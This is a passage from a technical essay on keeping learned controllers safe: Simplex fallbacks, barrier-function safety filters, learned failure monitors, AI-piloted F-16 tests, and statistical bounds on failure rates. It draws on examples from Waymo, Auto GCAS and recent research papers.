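The drone should still slow down after every alarm if slowing down causes a loss of only 1. The probability of a crash after an alarm is about 0.94%, so the expected loss from ignoring the alarm is 94. Over the million moments, responding to every alarm leads to a loss of about 10,000 from interventions and 50,000 from missed crashes, compared with 1,000,000 for never slowing down. If each intervention caused a loss of 200, the total would be about 2.07 million, and the drone would do better without the monitor. The break-even loss is about 94 per intervention, so false alarms are mainly a problem where intervening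 causes a large loss.

Unnecessary interventions are also a problem where a person can switch the monitor off. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes how engineers handled this for the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which pulls an F-16 fighter out of a dive if the pilot does not. During development, one pilot said that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably make pilots turn it off. The requirements therefore put "do no harm" and "do not interfere" ahead of preventing collisions.

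To define an unnecessary pull-up, researchers in 1995 had pilots dive towards the ground and start a recovery when they felt they had to. Engineers concluded from the results that the system would not annoy pilots if it waited until less than 1.5 seconds remained to start a recovery that would clear the ground. Waiting reduces unnecessary pull-ups because most attentive pilots have already pulled up by then, but it leaves little time to spare if something goes wrong.

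### Switching to a fallback controller

In May 2016, a student pilot passed out in a tight turn over Arizona, and the F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Its Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Hobbs and colleagues explain that the system repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would take if this manoeuvre started now, and compares it with a stored map of the terrain plus a buffer. It starts the manoeuvre when the predicted path touches the buffered terrain. The system does not compute the probability of a crash, and the check does not depend on why the aircraft is diving, so it would also work if a neural network were flying.

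Auto GCAS is an example of the *Simplex* design, which *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) described as 20 years old. The design has a high-performance controller that nobody has fully verified, a simpler fallback controller, and a switch between them. The switch depends on which states are *recoverable*, meaning the fallback can keep the system safe from then on. For the drone that falls at 2 m/s and can brake at 3.5 m/s² in the worst case, every height above 0.57 metres is recoverable.

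The switch has to act slightly before the state reaches the edge of that set, because the state changes between checks. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a common method, which shrinks the set by the furthest the state can move in one time step. With 50 checks a second, the falling drone needs another 4 centimetres of margin.

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) stresses that the fallback only needs a simple, verified way to keep or restore safety. The fallback does not have to be able to do the main controller's job. For a warehouse robot, it may just brake.

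When obstacles move, the program can compute the recoverable states while it runs. The method in *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) calculates a vehicle's *reachable set*, which is every position it could get to within a short time. If that set touches an obstacle or another vehicle's reachable set, the method switches to a collision-avoiding controller.

Even the fallback can be a neural network. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) checked the fallback's plans during operation instead of verifying the fallback in advance. The fallback proposes a complete escape plan at each step, and if the newest plan fails the check, the system follows the last one that passed. In one case study, groups of F-16s controlled by neural networks provably avoided collisions, even though the networks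 sometimes gave unsafe commands. The proof depends on the model used to check the plans, but not on an estimate of the networks' uncertainty.

### A safety filter, step by step

Simplex hands over control completely, which can make a machine lurch when it switches between controllers. A *safety filter* can instead change each command by the smallest amount that keeps the system safe. Many filters use a *barrier function*, a number that is positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge. Hobbs and colleagues apply this method to a vehicle approaching a wall, and it also works for the drone approaching the floor.

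Let y be the drone's height, v its speed of descent, and a the upward acceleration that the policy outputs. Full thrust gives a = 5 m/s², and a disturbance can add or subtract up to 1.5 m/s². Suppose the drone is at 1 metre, descending at 2 m/s, and the policy outputs a = 1 m/s².

1. The filter computes the barrier function h = 7y − v². The 7 is twice the worst-case braking of 3.5 m/s², so h is zero when the drone has just enough room to stop. Here h = 7 − 4 = 3.
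2. It works out how fast h would change if the disturbance pushed down as hard as possible. The formula is 2v(a − 5), which gives −16 per second for the requested command.
3. It compares this with a limit on how fast h may fall. The designer chooses the limit, which has to shrink to zero at the edge of the safe region. Here it is 2h per second, or 6, so the request fails.
4. It finds the commands that meet the limit. The condition 2v(a − 5) ≥ −2h gives a ≥ 5 − h/v, which is 3.5.
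5. It sends the allowed command closest to the request, a = 3.5. If the policy had requested 4, the filter would have left the command alone.

The table gives the lowest acceleration each filter allows at 2 m/s, first for a filter that treats the model as exact and then for the filter above.

| Height | Model treated as exact | Disturbance up to 1.5 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| 2 m | −3.0 | 0.0 |
| 1 m | 2.0 | 3.5 |
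| 0.57 m | 4.1 | 5.0 |
| 0.40 m | 5.0 | 5.6 (more than full thrust) |

Neither filter uses a probability, but the second can guarantee that the drone stays off the floor only because it is given a limit on the model's error. If the real disturbance were −3 m/s², a drone that reached 0.57 metres at 2 m/s would hit the floor at 1.3 m/s even under full braking. The filter that treats the model as exact also depends on an assumption about error, because its guarantee holds only if the error is zero.

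That bound, like any fixed worst-case range, counts as an explicit uncertainty estimate made at design time. Safety filters are therefore evidence against premise 5 only if the premise refers to estimates computed during operation. A filter whose buffer an engineer chose by feel might work just as well, but it would have no guarantee.

Designers can also estimate the bound from data. In *Providing Safety Assurances for Systems with Unknown Dynamics*, Wang, Borquez and Bansal (2024) trained an ensemble of neural networks to predict a system's motion and set the bound in each state to a multiple of the networks' standard deviation. The bound also grows with the size of the command, because the system's response to commands is uncertain. They then computed the states from which a controller could avoid failure under every error within the bound, and tested the method on a simulated pendulum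 and a small wheeled robot. They proved that the system is safe if the real errors stay within the bound. But designers choose the multiple by hand, and the bound can be too narrow if all the networks make the same mistake.

### Monitors that learn to predict failure

A filter needs a model of how the machine moves and a formula for what counts as unsafe. Neither is easy to write for a robot arm that picks up objects using camera images. Designers can instead train a monitor on examples of success and failure.

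In *Safe end-to-end imitation learning for model predictive control*, Lee, Saigol and Theodorou (2018) trained a network to drive by imitating a conventional controller and to output how uncertain each command was. When the uncertainty exceeded a threshold, the conventional controller took over. They set the threshold with reinforcement learning instead of by hand, and tested the system in simulation. This is premise 4 in its simplest form, but it requires a capable controller to be standing by.

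*TAIL-Safe* (Ahmed and Begum, 2026) predicts failure more directly. A robot arm learned from human demonstrations to pick up a particular sweet and to move an object to a bowl. The monitor scores each moment on whether the camera can see the object, whether the scene resembles the training images, and whether the gripper is well placed. A second network predicts the lowest combined score in the rest of the attempt. If the prediction is negative, the program adjusts the command in small steps that raise the predicted score. To collect failures without damaging anything, the team built a simulation from 100 photographs and ran about 500 disturbed attempts per task, of which roughly 40% failed.

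When the objects were moved or turned, the real arm succeeded in 20% to 25% of attempts without the monitor and in all 50 attempts at each task with it. Even so, 50 successes in a row are compatible with a failure rate of nearly 6%. In a separate test, the monitor missed 0.84% of dangerous cases and raised false alarms in 1.58% of safe ones. Its warnings came 410 milliseconds ahead on average, enough time for about eight commands.

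A monitor with these error rates can give mostly false alarms when failures are rare. In that test, 44% of attempts failed. If 44% of moments are dangerous, about 98% of the monitor's alarms are correct. If 1 moment in 10,000 is dangerous, only about 1 alarm in 160 is correct.

Ahmed and Begum also tested ensemble disagreement as an alarm, using five separately trained copies of the policy. Given one dangerous and one safe moment, it ranked the dangerous one higher 52.5% of the time, barely better than guessing. The copies tended to choose the same wrong action. This is a good reason not to assume that run-time uncertainty is the best warning, at least when a policy fails in fairly familiar conditions. One of the three scores in their own monitor measures how unfamiliar the scene is, but the monitor does not estimate how far its predictions may be wrong.

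Detecting danger is not enough to correct it. Another of the monitors they compared separated dangerous from safe moments almost perfectly, with a ranking score of 98.7%. But when the program used it to correct the robot's commands, only 6.9% of the corrections led to a safe action, according to the team's reference score. In most dangerous states, the monitor's output hardly changed with the command, so it gave no indication of which way to adjust the command.

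The successful monitor's predictions become unreliable if objects move by more than 5 centimetres or turn by more than 30 degrees. The simulation also predicted success for 8% of the grasps that failed in reality. The monitor's stated probabilities differed from the observed ones by 37 percentage points on average. It still worked as an alarm with a fixed threshold, but its probabilities were too inaccurate to use in the rule for deciding when to intervene.

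Uncertainty may be more useful when a robot is still learning. In *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) trained a filter to avoid both failures and any situation where an ensemble of models disagreed too much. As the robot collected data, the models agreed in more situations, so the filter allowed more actions. In simulations of a cart with a pole and a walking robot, the method reduced failures during training at least a hundredfold compared with established methods. The filter is trained entirely inside the learned model and uses the uncertainty estimate only during that training. Afterwards, it needs only the current state.

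### AI pilots with a human on board

The US Air Force and DARPA, the US military's research agency, have tested learned controllers where failure could kill someone. AI agents flew the X-62A VISTA, a modified F-16, in mock dogfights against a crewed F-16. The programme's manager told Defense News, in *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (2024), that the purpose was to show that such agents could be tested safely in air combat. According to Edwards Air Force Base, safety pilots on board could disengage the AI independently but never had to during the dogfights.

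Engineers had several other ways to limit the risk. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022), a hazard analysis for flight tests of a neural network on this kind of aircraft, restricts the tests to a smaller range of flight conditions than the aircraft can handle, so that the safety pilot has room to recover if the network crosses a boundary.

*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) reports that a barrier-function filter has also flown on the X-62A, completing all 14 test points in a week of flights, including some in which the pilot deliberately tried to break the safety limits. A human was flying in those tests, but a filter checks commands the same way whether they come from a person or a learned controller. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) tested such a filter with a neural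 network trained by reinforcement learning, but only in simulation.

In July 2026, DARPA (2026) announced that an AI agent had flown a standard F-16 fitted with a conversion kit from a programme called VENOM. A pilot stays in the cockpit to monitor the agent and can switch between human and AI control. The announcement does not mention an uncertainty estimate, and the pilot decides whether to take over.

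DARPA will next use the aircraft in *AIR*, a programme on air combat beyond visual range. One of the programme's two technical goals is to create fast models that "capture uncertainty", including uncertainty about the opponent, and improve with more data. This suggests that DARPA considers such estimates useful when agents must act on incomplete information. But a research goal is not evidence that uncertainty estimates have made AI pilots safer.

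The flights support premise 4 only for a controller with a trained human beside it. But Copp (2024), in *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride*, reported plans for more than 1,000 AI-enabled warplanes with nobody on board to flip the switch.

### Discarding low-confidence actions in a data centre

Google's data centre cooling controller is a clearer case of uncertainty estimates in regular use at run time. Gamble and Gao describe it in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (2018). Every five minutes, neural networks used readings from thousands of sensors to predict the effects of possible actions. The controller calculated a confidence level for each action, discarded those with low confidence, and chose the remaining action that used the least energy within the safety limits. Energy savings grew from about 12% to about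 30% over nine months.

The confidence check was one of eight safety mechanisms. A local system at the data centre checked every instruction again. Operators could take over at any time, returning the plant to its ordinary automatic rules. If the AI broke a safety constraint, control passed smoothly to a neutral state. Google also restricted the AI to a narrower range of settings than the equipment allowed, accepting smaller savings as a result.

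Gamble and Gao don't report how many bad actions the confidence check stopped, or whether the other seven mechanisms would have caught them. The case therefore shows that a company found run-time uncertainty estimates practical and worth including, but not that the system needed them. The setting was also favourable, because the controller had minutes to decide, billions of actions to choose from, and a fallback that had run the plant before the AI was installed.

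### When stopping is dangerous

Other machines have no harmless fallback. If the intervention itself leads to failure with probability r, the rule becomes

probability of failure without intervening > r + cost of intervening / loss from failure

With the drone's figures and r = 1 in 1,000, the threshold rises from 1 in 10,000 to 11 in 10,000. With r = 2%, the drone should ignore the alarms in the earlier example, because a crash follows only 0.94% of them. Responding safely to an alarm therefore requires knowing how risky the fallback is in the same conditions, as well as knowing that the learned controller has become unreliable. Those conditions may be just as unfamiliar to the fallback.

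*Learning When to Stop*, by Goel, Pei and Wang (2026), describes a policy that stops as soon as any of a small set of alternative policies, all consistent with the training data, disagrees with it. They prove that the policy rarely stops in familiar conditions and performs nearly as well as an expert until it stops. Their example is a car that pulls over in a blizzard. But their analysis doesn't count any harm that occurs after the stop, so it doesn't apply where stopping is itself dangerous, as it is for an aircraft in flight.

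Aircraft designers have to find a safe way for the aircraft to keep flying. Hobbs and colleagues mention flying in a circle that is known to be clear or, for spacecraft, moving to a safe orbit. Such plans need fuel, working sensors and enough room to reach the circle or orbit, so the controller has to switch to one while it still has all three.

A recovery can also be more dangerous than doing nothing. Auto GCAS does not activate during landing or aerial refuelling, or when the aircraft is too slow for the manoeuvre. It also stays off if a subsystem it relies on has failed. With a faulty navigation sensor, for example, it might roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. These rules prevent harmful interventions, but they leave the pilot without the system's protection in those conditions. Premise 4 is then false for Auto GCAS, no matter how good the warning is.

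Insulin pumps pose a similar problem, because too much insulin and too little are both dangerous. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) includes an artificial pancreas among its test cases. In the traditional Simplex design, once the fallback controller takes over, it stays in control. The paper's version can retrain the neural network after an unsafe command and return control to it, which matters if the fallback is safe but manages the patient's glucose less well than the network.

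Uncertainty can remove every safe option, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a patient's glucose will reach 300 without insulin and should end up between 70 and 180. One unit of insulin lowers it by 30 to 60, depending on the patient. Keeping the most sensitive patient above 70 allows at most 230/60 ≈ 3.8 units. Getting the least sensitive patient below 180 takes at least 120/30 = 4 units. No dose meets both limits, and stopping the pump leaves the patient at 300.

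A warning that the program is uncertain would help this patient only if someone could respond to it, but better information would help either way. If earlier readings showed that each unit lowers this patient's glucose by at least 35, any dose between about 3.4 and 3.8 units would meet both limits. A run-time estimate could use those readings to narrow the range of possible effects, but a bound fixed at the factory could not. A policy with a memory might choose the same dose without reporting a range, but then nobody could check beforehand that the dose was safe.

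## Measuring the robustness of a controller from outside

Engineers can measure a pump's or a drone's failure rate well even if it has no output estimating its own reliability. They run it many times, count the failures and work out how far the true rate could be from the observed one, which gives them the assurance uncertainty. This is difficult when failures have to be very rare, because it then takes a large number of trials.

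### The rule of three

Suppose a controller fails with the same probability p in every trial, and the trials are independent, so the result of one has no bearing on the others. The probability of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which such a clean record would have had only a 5% chance of happening:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is very close to −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

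p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. The same arithmetic explains why conformal prediction needed 30,000 calibration cases for a miss rate of 1 in 10,000. One failure in the n trials raises the bound to about 4.7/n, and two failures to about 6.3/n.

For a policy that gets through ten trials without a failure, the number As and colleagues ran on their walking robot, the bound is 26%. (The shortcut gives 30%, because p isn't small here.)

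The slot machine formula also shows how little we can conclude from a clean record. Someone who starts with no idea of the failure rate and sees n clean trials should put the chance of another n clean trials at (n + 1)/(2n + 1), or just over one half. By this estimate, a drone that has made 1,000 flights without a crash has roughly even odds of making 1,000 more without one.

### Targets that testing cannot reach

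Aircraft designers usually aim for at most one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours from any one kind of fault. To demonstrate this with 95% confidence, they would have to run the system for 3 billion hours, or about 342,000 years, without a failure. With 1,000 copies running day and night, it would take 342 years.

Butler and Finelli (1993) argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that using test data more cleverly doesn't solve this problem. Engineers can repair each fault as they find it and extrapolate from the falling failure rate, but nobody can check the extrapolation at such low rates. They can also have separate teams write several versions of a program and combine the outputs by vote, which works if the versions fail independently.

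Suppose each of three versions fails in one hour out of 100,000. If the failures are independent, the probability that at least two versions fail in the same hour is about 3 in 10 billion, which meets the target. But if 1% of one version's failures also affect another version, that probability is at least 1 in 10 million, a hundred times too high. The engineers would again need about 3 billion hours of testing to rule out shared failures.

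The argument applies equally to neural networks, because it doesn't depend on how the program was made. It doesn't rule out other kinds of evidence, such as a proof about a simple fallback controller.

Road deaths are much more common than catastrophic aircraft faults, but testing for them still takes a large number of miles. In *Driving to Safety*, a report for the RAND Corporation, Kalra and Paddock (2016) started from the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they are no worse than human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars averaging 25 miles per hour, day and night, would take 12.5 years to drive that far. Showing that the cars cause deaths at half the human rate would take 550 million miles without a death.

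### Waymo's 271 million miles

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has now driven almost exactly the first of those distances. Waymo's own analysis covers 271.3 million miles without a human driver, through June 2026, and includes crashes regardless of fault. The table gives crashes per million miles.

| Outcome | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
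| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

These differences are too large to be due to chance. The last row represents about three crashes, compared with the 58 predicted by the benchmark, and even the upper end of a 95% interval around three crashes is only about 0.03 per million miles. The accuracy of the benchmark is a larger source of doubt.

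Waymo built the benchmark from police-reported crashes in the same areas, and gave more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. The weighting matters because the benchmark for injury crashes is 1.95 in Phoenix and 6.71 in San Francisco. Waymo also raised the injury benchmark to allow for the estimated 32% of injury crashes not reported to the police. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. The benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers, so comparing against it shows whether Waymo improves on present traffic, not whether it matches a sober and attentive driver. Waymo considers the second comparison valuable too, but nobody knows how many miles sober drivers cover.

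An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety used a different measure and fewer miles. It found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, over about 50 million driverless miles, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) reports that the study covered police-reportable crashes in four cities from 2021 to 2024, and that Waymo's rate was higher than the human rate only in Austin. In Waymo's own analysis, which includes later miles and counts only more serious crashes, Austin looks about as good as the other cities.

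The evidence on deaths is much weaker. Waymo doesn't report fatal crashes separately, because it has too few miles for a statistically significant comparison. By the rule of three, 271.3 million miles without a fatal crash would give an upper bound of 1.1 per 100 million miles, about the same as Kalra and Paddock's figure for human drivers. With one fatal crash the bound would be 1.7, and with two, 2.3.

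The analysis also combines many software releases. That is reasonable for judging Waymo's effect on road safety so far, but an operator has to decide about the newest release. If a new release has driven 10 million miles without a serious injury, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.3 per million miles, which is above the human benchmark of 0.21. The release would need more than 14 million miles without a serious injury before its own record showed that it was better than the benchmark. Until then, the case for it depends on assuming that it resembles its predecessors, and on Waymo's tests before release.

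These figures describe a whole system of cars, software, remote assistants and operating rules. The comparison is with human drivers, not with a similar system that handles uncertainty differently, so the figures are not evidence for or against uncertainty estimates inside a controller.

### Three cars in one closure

On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, California. Inquisitr's *Waymo suspends freeway operations across its markets* (2026) reports that the next day another Waymo car tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. Waymo said nobody was hurt at the closure and no car hit anything. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the state barred the company's driverless cars from its freeways starting 11 November, citing an "imminent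 hazard to public safety". Waymo also suspended freeway rides in its other markets.

Waymo had already recalled its software in June after 13 construction-zone incidents in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area, according to *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall* (Curry, 2026). The cars returned to freeways in July with updated software, and California officials said the incursions recurred despite the corrective actions.

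It would have been hard to foresee this problem from the 271 million miles of driving. Waymo's benchmark leaves out freeways, where the company says it has driven only limited miles, and a car that enters a closure without hitting anything doesn't count as a crash. Waymo's cars could therefore have a low crash rate on city streets and still have a serious fault on freeways.

The closure also violates the rule of three's assumption that failures are independent. If each car had independently had a 1 in 10,000 chance of entering the closure, the chance of three given cars all doing so would have been one in a trillion. The cars presumably shared a fault, so if one misread the site, others were likely to misread it too.

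Shared faults make a clean record less informative than it looks. In May, Waymo said that its cars pass through construction zones more than 10,000 times a day, as Fox Business' *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns* reports. That is about 300,000 times a month. Suppose, for illustration, that those passages covered 3,000 different sites, with 100 passages at each, and that no car made a mistake. The number of independent trials they are worth is about

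n/(1 + (k − 1)r)

where n is the number of passages, k is the number per site, and r is the correlation between cars at the same site. The results are:

| Correlation between cars at a site | Independent trials | Upper bound on error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 0.1 | 27,500 | 1 in 9,200 |
| 1 | 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

A larger fleet adds passages quickly but adds new kinds of site slowly, so the bound improves much less than the mileage suggests.

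A shared fault can also do more harm than independent faults with the same average failure rate. If each of 4,000 cars has an independent 1 in 4,000 chance of failing on any day, about one car fails per day. If all 4,000 fail together on one day in 4,000, the average is the same, but a city has to deal with thousands of failures at once. Human drivers make mistakes too, but millions of them don't all start making the same new mistake overnight.

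### Looking for rare failures in simulation

Simulated trials are cheap, so engineers can run far more of them than real ones, and they can choose which to run. *Importance sampling* makes rare dangers common in the simulator and then corrects for having done so. Suppose a strong gust hits a drone in 1 flight out of 10,000 and makes it crash 30% of the time. The true crash rate is 3 in 100,000, but 1,000 ordinary simulated flights would probably contain no gust at all. Importance sampling works like this:

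1. The engineers put a gust in half of the simulated flights.
2. Of 1,000 flights, about 500 have a gust, and about 150 of those crash.
3. Gusts are now 5,000 times as common as in reality, so each crash counts as 1/5,000 of a crash.
4. The estimate is 150/5,000 = 0.03 crashes per 1,000 flights, or 3 in 100,000.

The typical random error in this estimate is about 7.5%. Ordinary simulation would need nearly 6 million flights to be as precise.

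But the estimate can be precise and wrong. If gusts really hit 1 flight in 1,000, the crash rate is ten times the estimate, and no number of simulated flights would reveal it. The engineers could also have focused on the wrong danger. Suppose the drone has a second fault that makes it crash in 1 flight in 10,000 in still air. The 500 simulated flights without a gust would include no such crash 95% of the time, and the estimate would then be less than a quarter of the true rate. By the rule of three, those 500 flights show only that the crash rate in still air is below 0.6%.

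*Adaptive stress testing* helps engineers find dangers they haven't thought of. A search algorithm, often reinforcement learning, controls the gusts, sensor errors and other vehicles in the simulator. Its reward increases as the controller gets closer to failure and decreases when the disturbances are unlikely, so it tends to find the most probable ways to crash. Researchers developed the method on ACAS X, a system that tells pilots how to avoid a mid-air collision. The method produces examples of failure but doesn't estimate the failure rate. A search that finds no failures doesn't put a bound on that rate either, because the algorithm may have searched in the wrong places.

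### Worst-case margins

Sometimes engineers can cover every case in a stated set without sampling any. The balancing robot is stable if the motor's response b multiplied by the gain k is between 0.5 and 2.5. With the worst-case gain of 1.36, the robot is stable for any b between 0.37 and 1.83. Engineers call the room between the stated range and instability the *margins*. The stated range was 0.4 to 1.8, so the weakest motor could be about 8% weaker than expected and the strongest about 2% stronger before the robot became unstable.

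The cautious gain of 1.2 has a lower limit of 0.417, so it fails on the weakest motors in the range. Random testing could easily miss this problem. If responses are spread evenly over the range, only 1.2% of motors are that weak, so a random sample of 100 robots would include none of them about 30% of the time.

A margin requires no probabilities or test flights, but it depends on the model and the stated set. For a neural network that controls a complicated robot, calculating the margin exactly is usually too hard, so engineers go back to sampling.

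### Certificates from sampled scenarios

*Statistical verification* applies the rule of three to simulated scenarios. Engineers state how scenarios arise, draw them at random, and check the controller on each. If it never fails, they can state with confidence 1 − δ that its probability of failure is at most ε. The number of scenarios this takes is about

ln(1/δ)/ε

Certifying a failure probability of at most 1 in 10,000, with a one-in-a-million chance that the certificate is wrong, takes about 138,000 scenarios. Running that many would be impractical with real drones but is routine in simulation.

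*Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment* (Curcio, Cao and Caccamo, 2026) builds this check into training. Each scenario has a starting state, drawn evenly from a chosen region, and a sequence of disturbances. If the neural network breaks a safety constraint in any new scenario, the program adds that scenario to the training set and trains the network again. Once the network passes, the program enlarges the region and repeats the process. This produces a policy and a region of starting states for which it has passed the check.

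The verified region was 6 times as large as one certified by control theory for a cart that balances a pole, and 224 times as large for a quadrotor. If the quadrotor's region covers twelve state variables, as is usual, a 224-fold increase in volume makes it only about 57% wider in each direction. Policies from late in training, which had large verified regions, worked better on real hardware than those from the first stage. This suggests that the size of the region is a helpful sign of a policy's quality before deployment.

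Like Gigaflow's driving record, though, the certificate covers only the simulator and the scenarios its designers specified.

Each test has some chance of passing a bad controller, so engineers who keep training and testing new controllers also become more likely to pass a bad one. If they test 20 bad controllers, each with an independent 5% chance of passing, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes.

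### Judging a new policy from the old one's data

*Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) addresses both problems with Dejavu, a method for engineers who want to replace a safe policy running on a real machine with one trained in a simulator. Before the new policy runs on the machine, Dejavu uses only recordings of the old policy to put an upper bound on the new policy's expected safety cost there. The bound holds however inaccurate the simulator is, because Dejavu does not use the simulator to evaluate the new policy.

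The method uses importance sampling, but it corrects for how often each action is chosen instead of how often gusts occur. Suppose a robot reaches a corner where the old policy speeds up 20% of the time and the new one would do so 30% of the time. In 1,000 recorded runs, the old policy speeds up 200 times and breaks a safety limit in 60 of those runs only, a violation rate of 6%. The new policy would speed up 1.5 times as often, so each violation counts 1.5 times, and the new policy's estimated violation rate is 90/1,000, or 9%.

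The program multiplies the ratios from all the steps so far. Ten steps with a ratio of 1.5 give a product of 58, so one unusual run could dominate the estimate. Dejavu therefore caps the product, at 2.7 in the experiments, and the training keeps the new policy close to the old one. The old policy also has to choose its actions partly at random, because recordings contain no information about actions it never takes.

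#### The test

To turn the estimate into a guarantee, the program makes a series of imaginary bets that the new policy is safe. It starts with 1 unit of money. Let Y be the corrected cost of a recorded run, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and let m be the cost limit on the same scale. After each run, the program multiplies its money by

1 + λ(m − Y)

where λ is a stake that it chose before looking at that run. Cheap runs increase the money and expensive ones reduce it. If the new policy's true average cost is at or above the limit, the bets cannot make money on average. By a theorem that the mathematician Jean Ville published in 1939, the probability that the money ever reaches 1/α is then at most α. Dejavu accepts the new policy when the money reaches 1/α.

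Suppose m is 0.1, λ is 0.5 and α is 5%, so the money has to reach 20. A run with no cost multiplies it by 1.05, so 62 such runs are enough. A run with the highest possible cost multiplies it by 0.55, which cancels out about 12 runs with no cost.

Engineers can check the total after every run and stop as soon as the policy passes. An ordinary 95% test would lose its guarantee if they did this, because each check would give the policy another chance to pass by luck.

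Dejavu also limits the chance of ever accepting an unsafe policy, however many policies the engineers test. In the simplest version, the first test gets half of an overall error budget, the second a sixth, the third a twelfth, and so on, so the shares never total more than the budget. Smaller shares make later tests harder to pass, so Dejavu adds a successful test's share to those of later tests, and reuses the old policy's recordings when a candidate fails. Tangri and Calliess set the budget at 7.5% and allowed another 2.5% for the chance that the initial policy was unsafe. The probability that any deployed policy exceeds the cost limit is then at most 10%.

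#### What the guarantee assumes

The guarantee needs no accurate simulator, but it does need several other things:

- The cost of a single step has a known maximum.
- The product of the ratios never exceeds the cap.
- The engineers do not use recordings of the current policy, or its test results, to train or choose the candidates for replacing it.
- The first policy is safe.
- The recorded runs are independent, and the machine and its starting conditions do not change over time.

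The last assumption excludes much of what went wrong on the freeways. Recordings from before a motor is damaged, or before a new kind of closure appears, do not show how the new policy would respond afterwards. Tangri and Calliess list changing conditions as a subject for future work.

A poor simulator still makes the method slower. Let s be the gap between the new policy's average cost and the limit, and σ the standard deviation of the corrected costs. When the costs vary a lot, the number of runs needed grows roughly with σ²/s², so halving the gap quadruples the number of runs. A simulator that makes the machine look safer than it is tends to produce policies with a small gap or none, and those with none should almost never pass.

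#### Results on three simulated tasks

Dejavu was tested on a running robot with a speed limit, a robot that must reach a goal past 16 hazard areas, and a small grid of ice. A second simulator stood in for the real machine and differed from the first in ways that made it more dangerous. For example, the robots' motors responded 10% to 30% more strongly. Each method had 20 complete runs per task, and every run included a series of policies.

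Dejavu satisfied its safety guarantee on all three tasks and earned more reward than the other two methods that stayed safe. One of these, an older testing method that also bounds a new policy's cost from old data, hardly improved on the first policy. The other, SPiDR, used no data from the second simulator in training, whereas Dejavu used about 9 million steps on each of the robot tasks. However, tuning SPiDR's penalty required trial runs in that simulator. A fourth method, which trained directly on the "real" machine, earned the most reward but often broke the cost limit.

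Twenty runs are too few to confirm a failure rate of at most 10%, though. Even if no policy had exceeded the cost limit in any run, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate would be 14%.

One of the assumptions also failed in the experiments. The product of the ratios should average exactly 1, but after capping it averaged 0.80 for the running robot, 0.92 for the robot among hazards and 0.98 on the ice. The cap removed up to a fifth of the weight, which always leads to an underestimate of the new policy's cost. If it removed a fifth at every step, the estimate could in theory miss as much as 20 of the running robot's cost, when the limit was 5. The results suggest the real error was much smaller, but the mathematical guarantee does not strictly cover this case.

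#### An average, not a worst case

Dejavu, like SPiDR, limits the expected cost, so a policy can meet the limit despite some very bad runs. The running robot's cost is 1 for each step above the speed limit, with later steps counting slightly less, so a robot that speeds throughout a run has a cost of about 100. A policy that speeds throughout one run in 20 and never in the others has an average cost of 5 and meets the cost limit, as does a policy that speeds briefly in every run.

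Engineers could instead count only wrecks and set the limit at 1 in 10,000 runs, but the test would then need far more data. With α at 5% and the same cap and betting rules, the old policy would have to complete at least 163,000 runs without a wreck. By the rule of three, testing the new policy directly would take about 30,000 runs without a wreck, though each run would put the machine at risk. Dejavu avoids the danger of testing an unproven policy, but it still needs many trials when failures are rare.

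### Outside evidence and premise 5

Engineers can use all these methods on a controller that doesn't estimate its uncertainty while it runs. If a fleet has a low failure rate over enough varied trials, its operator has good reason to trust it in similar conditions, whatever the software computes internally. This is strong evidence against premise 5 if the premise means that only run-time estimates can justify trust.

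People still need explicit uncertainty when they measure a controller's robustness from outside. The rule of three gives a range for the failure rate, a margin depends on a stated set of motors, and Dejavu's guarantee has a 10% chance of being wrong. If engineers report only that "the drone has flown many times without trouble", nobody can tell whether the record supports a failure rate of 1 in 10 or 1 in 10,000.

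A measured failure rate helps an operator decide whether to put cars on the freeway, but it can't stop a car that is about to enter a closure. Preventing that requires something that works while the car is driving, such as an uncertainty estimate, a map of closures or a safety driver.

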